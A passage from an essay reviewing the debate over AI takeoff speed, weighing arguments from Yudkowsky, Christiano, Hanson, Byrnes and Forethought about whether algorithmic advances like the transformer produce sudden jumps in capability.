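In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argues more broadly that a system can have 19 of the 20 ideas it needs and still have far less than 95% of the effect. He says people may one day look back on GPT-3 as a precursor of something transformative, but that it had not changed society because it was below the necessary threshold. He also asks where the company is that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. Similarly, about an hour before physicists in Chicago built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, they had one that was almost self-sustaining.

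The two men therefore disagree about what counts as a jump. Christiano calls progress gradual if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that doubling currently takes about 25 years, and that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Christiano would also be very surprised if AI systems went from being much slower than humans at improving AI to runaway progress in less than a year.

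Yudkowsky rejects economic output as a test. Regulators and shortages of housing and land keep new technology from affecting output quickly, so he expects it to grow at its usual pace until an AI can bypass the economy. If he is right, we can't judge how close that point is from steady output before it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about which past technologies resemble AI. Christiano compares it to computers, cars, solar panels and most other inventions, and thinks Yudkowsky's argument requires it to resemble nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky says the Wright brothers' first aircraft would support his argument equally well, because he is talking about the first time an invention works, while Christiano is describing an industry. Christiano replies that the Wright Flyer needed much improvement before it mattered, and that by then aircraft were an industry. Even the atomic bomb took years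 and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

The transformer fits Christiano's account fairly well. It began as a translation program and became important only after three years and a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Christiano also said in 2021 that new ideas in deep learning were increasingly equivalent to modest increases in model size, and that big surprises were becoming rarer. Chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning for reasoning came later, and each improved performance on mathematics by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Those gains were more than modest, but far smaller than the gain in Go.

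Christiano's main complaint was that Yudkowsky offered no short-term predictions that would show whether AI was different from other technologies. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same complaint about Hanson. According to Hanson, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending".

### Whether AI research is lumpier than other research

Hanson replied with an argument from an earlier post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements and only rarely from a big one, or "lump". A single firm can profit greatly from one secret invention, but a country's economy draws on so many firms that no single invention changes it much. An AI with human-level ability across the economy would have a range of skills closer to a country's than a firm's, while a Go program's range is like that of ordinary software. He asked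 anyone who thought AI was different to compile a dataset of software projects showing the difference.

One reader offered a small example from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program that won the challenge of beating top human players gained about 400 Elo points in its last year of development. A couple of changes were worth 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many were worth less.

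Hanson later proposed using citations to measure the size of advances, reasoning that researchers cite a big advance more often than a small one. A few papers in every field get a large share of the citations, and he found that this pattern is remarkably similar across fields. He said that finding recent machine-learning research to be unusually lumpy by this measure could change his mind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that academic progress is not lumpy in any field by this standard. In Overcoming Bias' *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he concludes that a sudden takeoff from one small system is unlikely.

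Citations may be similar across fields for a different reason. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that nearly all of them come from universities, so the measure misses research that companies and armies keep secret. The commenter's examples were marketing and algorithmic trading, where the most advanced work is probably secret. A citation also shows only that someone mentioned a paper, not how much compute the idea saved.

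Compute-equivalent gains measure lumpiness more directly, and the estimates conflict. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the logarithmic gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to the transformer alone, which is very lumpy, but their figure depends on a long extrapolation. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a share of about 23%, from a 9.6-fold gain for the transformer out of 22,000-fold overall. Recent records in the NanoGPT speedrun improve on the previous one by little more than 1% on average, which is much closer to Hanson's picture.

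Hanson also asked for lumps with unusually wide economic scope. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a reason to expect them. A network trained on chess is no use at Go, but the algorithm that trained it can learn either game. Engineers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots, which is the kind of breadth Hanson wanted to see. The transformer didn't give one firm a lasting lead, though, because Google published the design and other firms adopted it.

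### Byrnes's argument from a low ceiling

Byrnes expects a sudden jump because algorithms have improved rather little since the transformer, although this may at first seem to suggest the opposite. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes two schools of thought. One holds that people working on a machine learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other holds that many improvements remain, which will take thousands of person-years to find and will add up to a gain of several orders of magnitude. Byrnes favours the first, and cites his estimate of a less than tenfold gain since 2018 as support.

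How suddenly AI might arrive depends partly on how inefficient the first working version is. Suppose a new kind of AI could match a human expert with 10^22 FLOP of training if its algorithms were as good as possible. If the first working version is 10,000 times less efficient, it needs 10^26 FLOP. Only a few companies could afford this, and the rest of the world would see years of weaker, cheaper systems while researchers improved the method. If the first version is only five times less efficient, it needs 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Many groups could train it immediately, and a company with a large cluster could go well past human level in its next run.

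Byrnes loosely associates the first school with Christiano, the best-known opponent of sudden jumps. In 2018 Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could have nearly reached the state of the art in about three years. Byrnes mostly agrees but makes an exception for new paradigms, which he thinks can be hard to find. If researchers quickly perfect the methods they already know, most of the remaining surprises come from finding new ones.

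He does not consider the history of language models strong evidence, and says that other cases, such as image recognition, might look different. He also thinks the paradigm he expects would arrive more suddenly than language models did, for two reasons. Its abilities would not depend on training data, and it would need very little compute to go from random parameters to general intelligence, so researchers could test ideas quickly.

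Most of Byrnes's case rests on those two assumptions. By his own account, the learning algorithms of 2018 were within about a factor of ten of today's in efficiency, yet OpenAI's first GPT was weak because it lacked the compute, data and post-training that made its successors strong. Efficient algorithms did not produce a sudden jump then, and they would do so in Byrnes's scenario only because the new paradigm would not need large amounts of compute and data. We cannot tell from the record of language models whether such a paradigm exists.

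One reader concluded nearly the opposite from the same numbers, arguing that if software improvements soon run out, AI systems that automate AI research would gain only modestly from them. Progress would then stay slow until someone built much more computing capacity. Both conclusions can be right, since the reader's conclusion is about improvements to the current paradigm and the other is about the arrival of a new one.

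Another reader objected that Byrnes had left out instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which also let a smaller model match a larger one and so could count as efficiency gains. The reader added that the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself are training data, but a better algorithm produced them. Including Epoch AI's estimate of about tenfold for reasoning models would raise Byrnes's total to nearly a hundredfold on mathematics and science tests, which would weaken the case for a low ceiling. Byrnes replied that he considers these changes important and excluded them only because his post was about particular claims of training efficiency.

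Forethought's article on data bottlenecks describes a problem for research done by AI systems instead of people. Today's models can work with the transformer because they trained on millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs about it. A new technique would have no such material, so an AI that matches human researchers on current methods might fall behind them on methods it has just invented. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow AI-led progress without stopping it.

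### Gains that grow with compute

A method whose gain grows with compute can look useless in a small test and prove very valuable in a large one. A laboratory that tested it only on small models would drop it, and the first one to try it in a large run could unexpectedly gain the equivalent of years of compute growth at once.

When a method's advantage grows with the size of training runs, finding it later produces a larger jump. Forethought imagines an algorithm that would give a threefold gain if found today and a hundredfold gain if found when training runs are much larger. But the growing advantage also makes the method harder to miss. Forethought argues that if nobody had thought of the transformer, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM in 2026, because it would be perhaps a hundred times more efficient, compared with a thousand times for a well-built one. Researchers would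 therefore probably find it before long.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain from the transformer rises from 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute to 352-fold at 2023 levels, or by about 29% a year. These estimates suggest that each year of delay in inventing the transformer would have added roughly two months of compute growth to the eventual jump. Most of the jump would have come from the gain already available in 2017, which equals about three years of compute growth.

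Whether the benefit arrives all at once also depends on when researchers find the change. They found the transformer when large training runs were still small, so its gain took six years and heavy spending on chips to grow from 77-fold to 352-fold. If they had found it in 2023, developers could have used the whole gain in their next training run. Reinforcement learning for reasoning falls in between, since developers could scale it up within about a year using computers they already had.

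Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale, since a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn, and small models stop improving at a lower level. It knows of no experiment that measures the effect. One would be hard to design, because reinforcement learning follows many other training stages that also affect the result.

These gains could either lower or raise forecasts of future progress. They lower them if the past is a good guide, because much of the measured progress in algorithms needed ever-larger training runs. Forethought estimates that progress would have been about half as fast with compute held fixed. Its article on data bottlenecks applies a similar figure to the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving AI software without additional hardware. This process speeds up if r, roughly the number of times software efficiency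 doubles for each doubling of research effort, is above 1. If algorithms improve half as fast with compute fixed, the estimate of r also halves, so a value of 1.4 would become 0.7 and the process would slow down. Forethought says this could very plausibly block the explosion.

Scale-dependent gains could also raise forecasts, because they make the past a worse guide. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile, researchers working at 10^32 FLOP might find methods that nobody could have noticed at 10^27. Forethought gives the human brain as a suggestive example, since it is largely a scaled-up primate brain but can do calculations that no other primate can.

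Governments that wanted to avoid sudden jumps would have to weigh these effects. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. Forethought argues that if much of that fall needs larger runs, the cap would work better than its designers think and restricting research would be less necessary. A plan called *AI 2040* would instead let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms. Forethought doubts this could work, because larger runs would make the best new ideas easy to see.

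### What the cases can prove

The transformer, instruction tuning, chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning for reasoning are famous because they worked. Nobody keeps a list of short ideas that researchers tried and abandoned, so these cases show that a short idea can produce a large gain, but not how often this happens.

This selection matters less for the question of whether very large jumps happen. The seven changes or groups of changes with the best-documented gains include the largest found since 2017, and none was worth ten years of compute growth. In a random sample of seven, that result would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 35%, which would produce no such jump about 5% of the time. Because these seven include the largest gains, smaller changes are even less likely to have been worth ten years. The same reasoning can therefore be extended to 40 changes,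 roughly the number of innovations that one of Byrnes's readers credits to the field, which lowers the limit to about 7%. This calculation treats the changes as independent, though they all improve the same kind of model. Even a rate of 1% would be important if a single jump were enough to produce a very powerful system.

Comparisons with other technologies have a worse selection problem. Alexander describes the debate as "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's analogy with one of its own. Yudkowsky prefers Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, while Christiano prefers the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, ships and computers. Yudkowsky suspects that people who like smooth graphs look for industries that have them. Christiano says his side has examined every example it could find, and that hardly anyone can name a technology that jumped the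 way Yudkowsky expects AI to. In 2013, Yudkowsky concluded that the available analogies contradict one another and that forecasters should instead reason about how AI works.

Elicitation creates a different problem, because counting chain-of-thought prompting as a new ability credits a short sentence with what GPT-3 had learned from an enormous training run. Yet this case also counts against part of Christiano's reply to the argument from chimpanzees, the assumption that companies will take easy gains as soon as they appear. The companies building language models wanted them to be useful, but they left a large gain unused for eighteen months after users first reported it. Christiano could fairly answer that the delay was short and that the gain was small compared with the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

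The comparison with chimpanzees is also the hardest to test with this record. Yudkowsky believes that there is a deeper kind of general intelligence, and that gradient descent has so far reproduced many human skills without it, by learning shallow patterns from huge amounts of data. He said in 2021 that GPT-3 could handle a wide range of problems but was less intelligent than a chimpanzee. If he is right, every change from the transformer onwards has improved this shallow learning, and we can't infer from the size or smoothness of those gains how suddenly someone might find the deeper kind. Christiano objects that a claim protected in this way makes no predictions that anyone can check in advance.

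Christiano's explanation of Go leaves room for a sudden jump from an undiscovered paradigm. Companies compete hard to build products that sell, and a deeper kind of intelligence might be worth little until it was nearly complete. Few people would then work on it, even in a crowded industry, just as few worked on Go. The first well-funded team to succeed could jump a long way ahead. This neglect would be harder to spot than it was with Go, where anyone could see how little effort was going into the programs, because nobody can measure the effort going into a paradigm that no one has identified.

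Forethought's article on data bottlenecks points out that evolution produced a broadly useful way of learning without selecting for breadth. AI companies can test a learning method in one field after another and improve it where it fails, so they may find a broadly useful one faster than evolution did. These tests would also reveal partly successful versions first, which is why Christiano expects developers to anticipate such a method.
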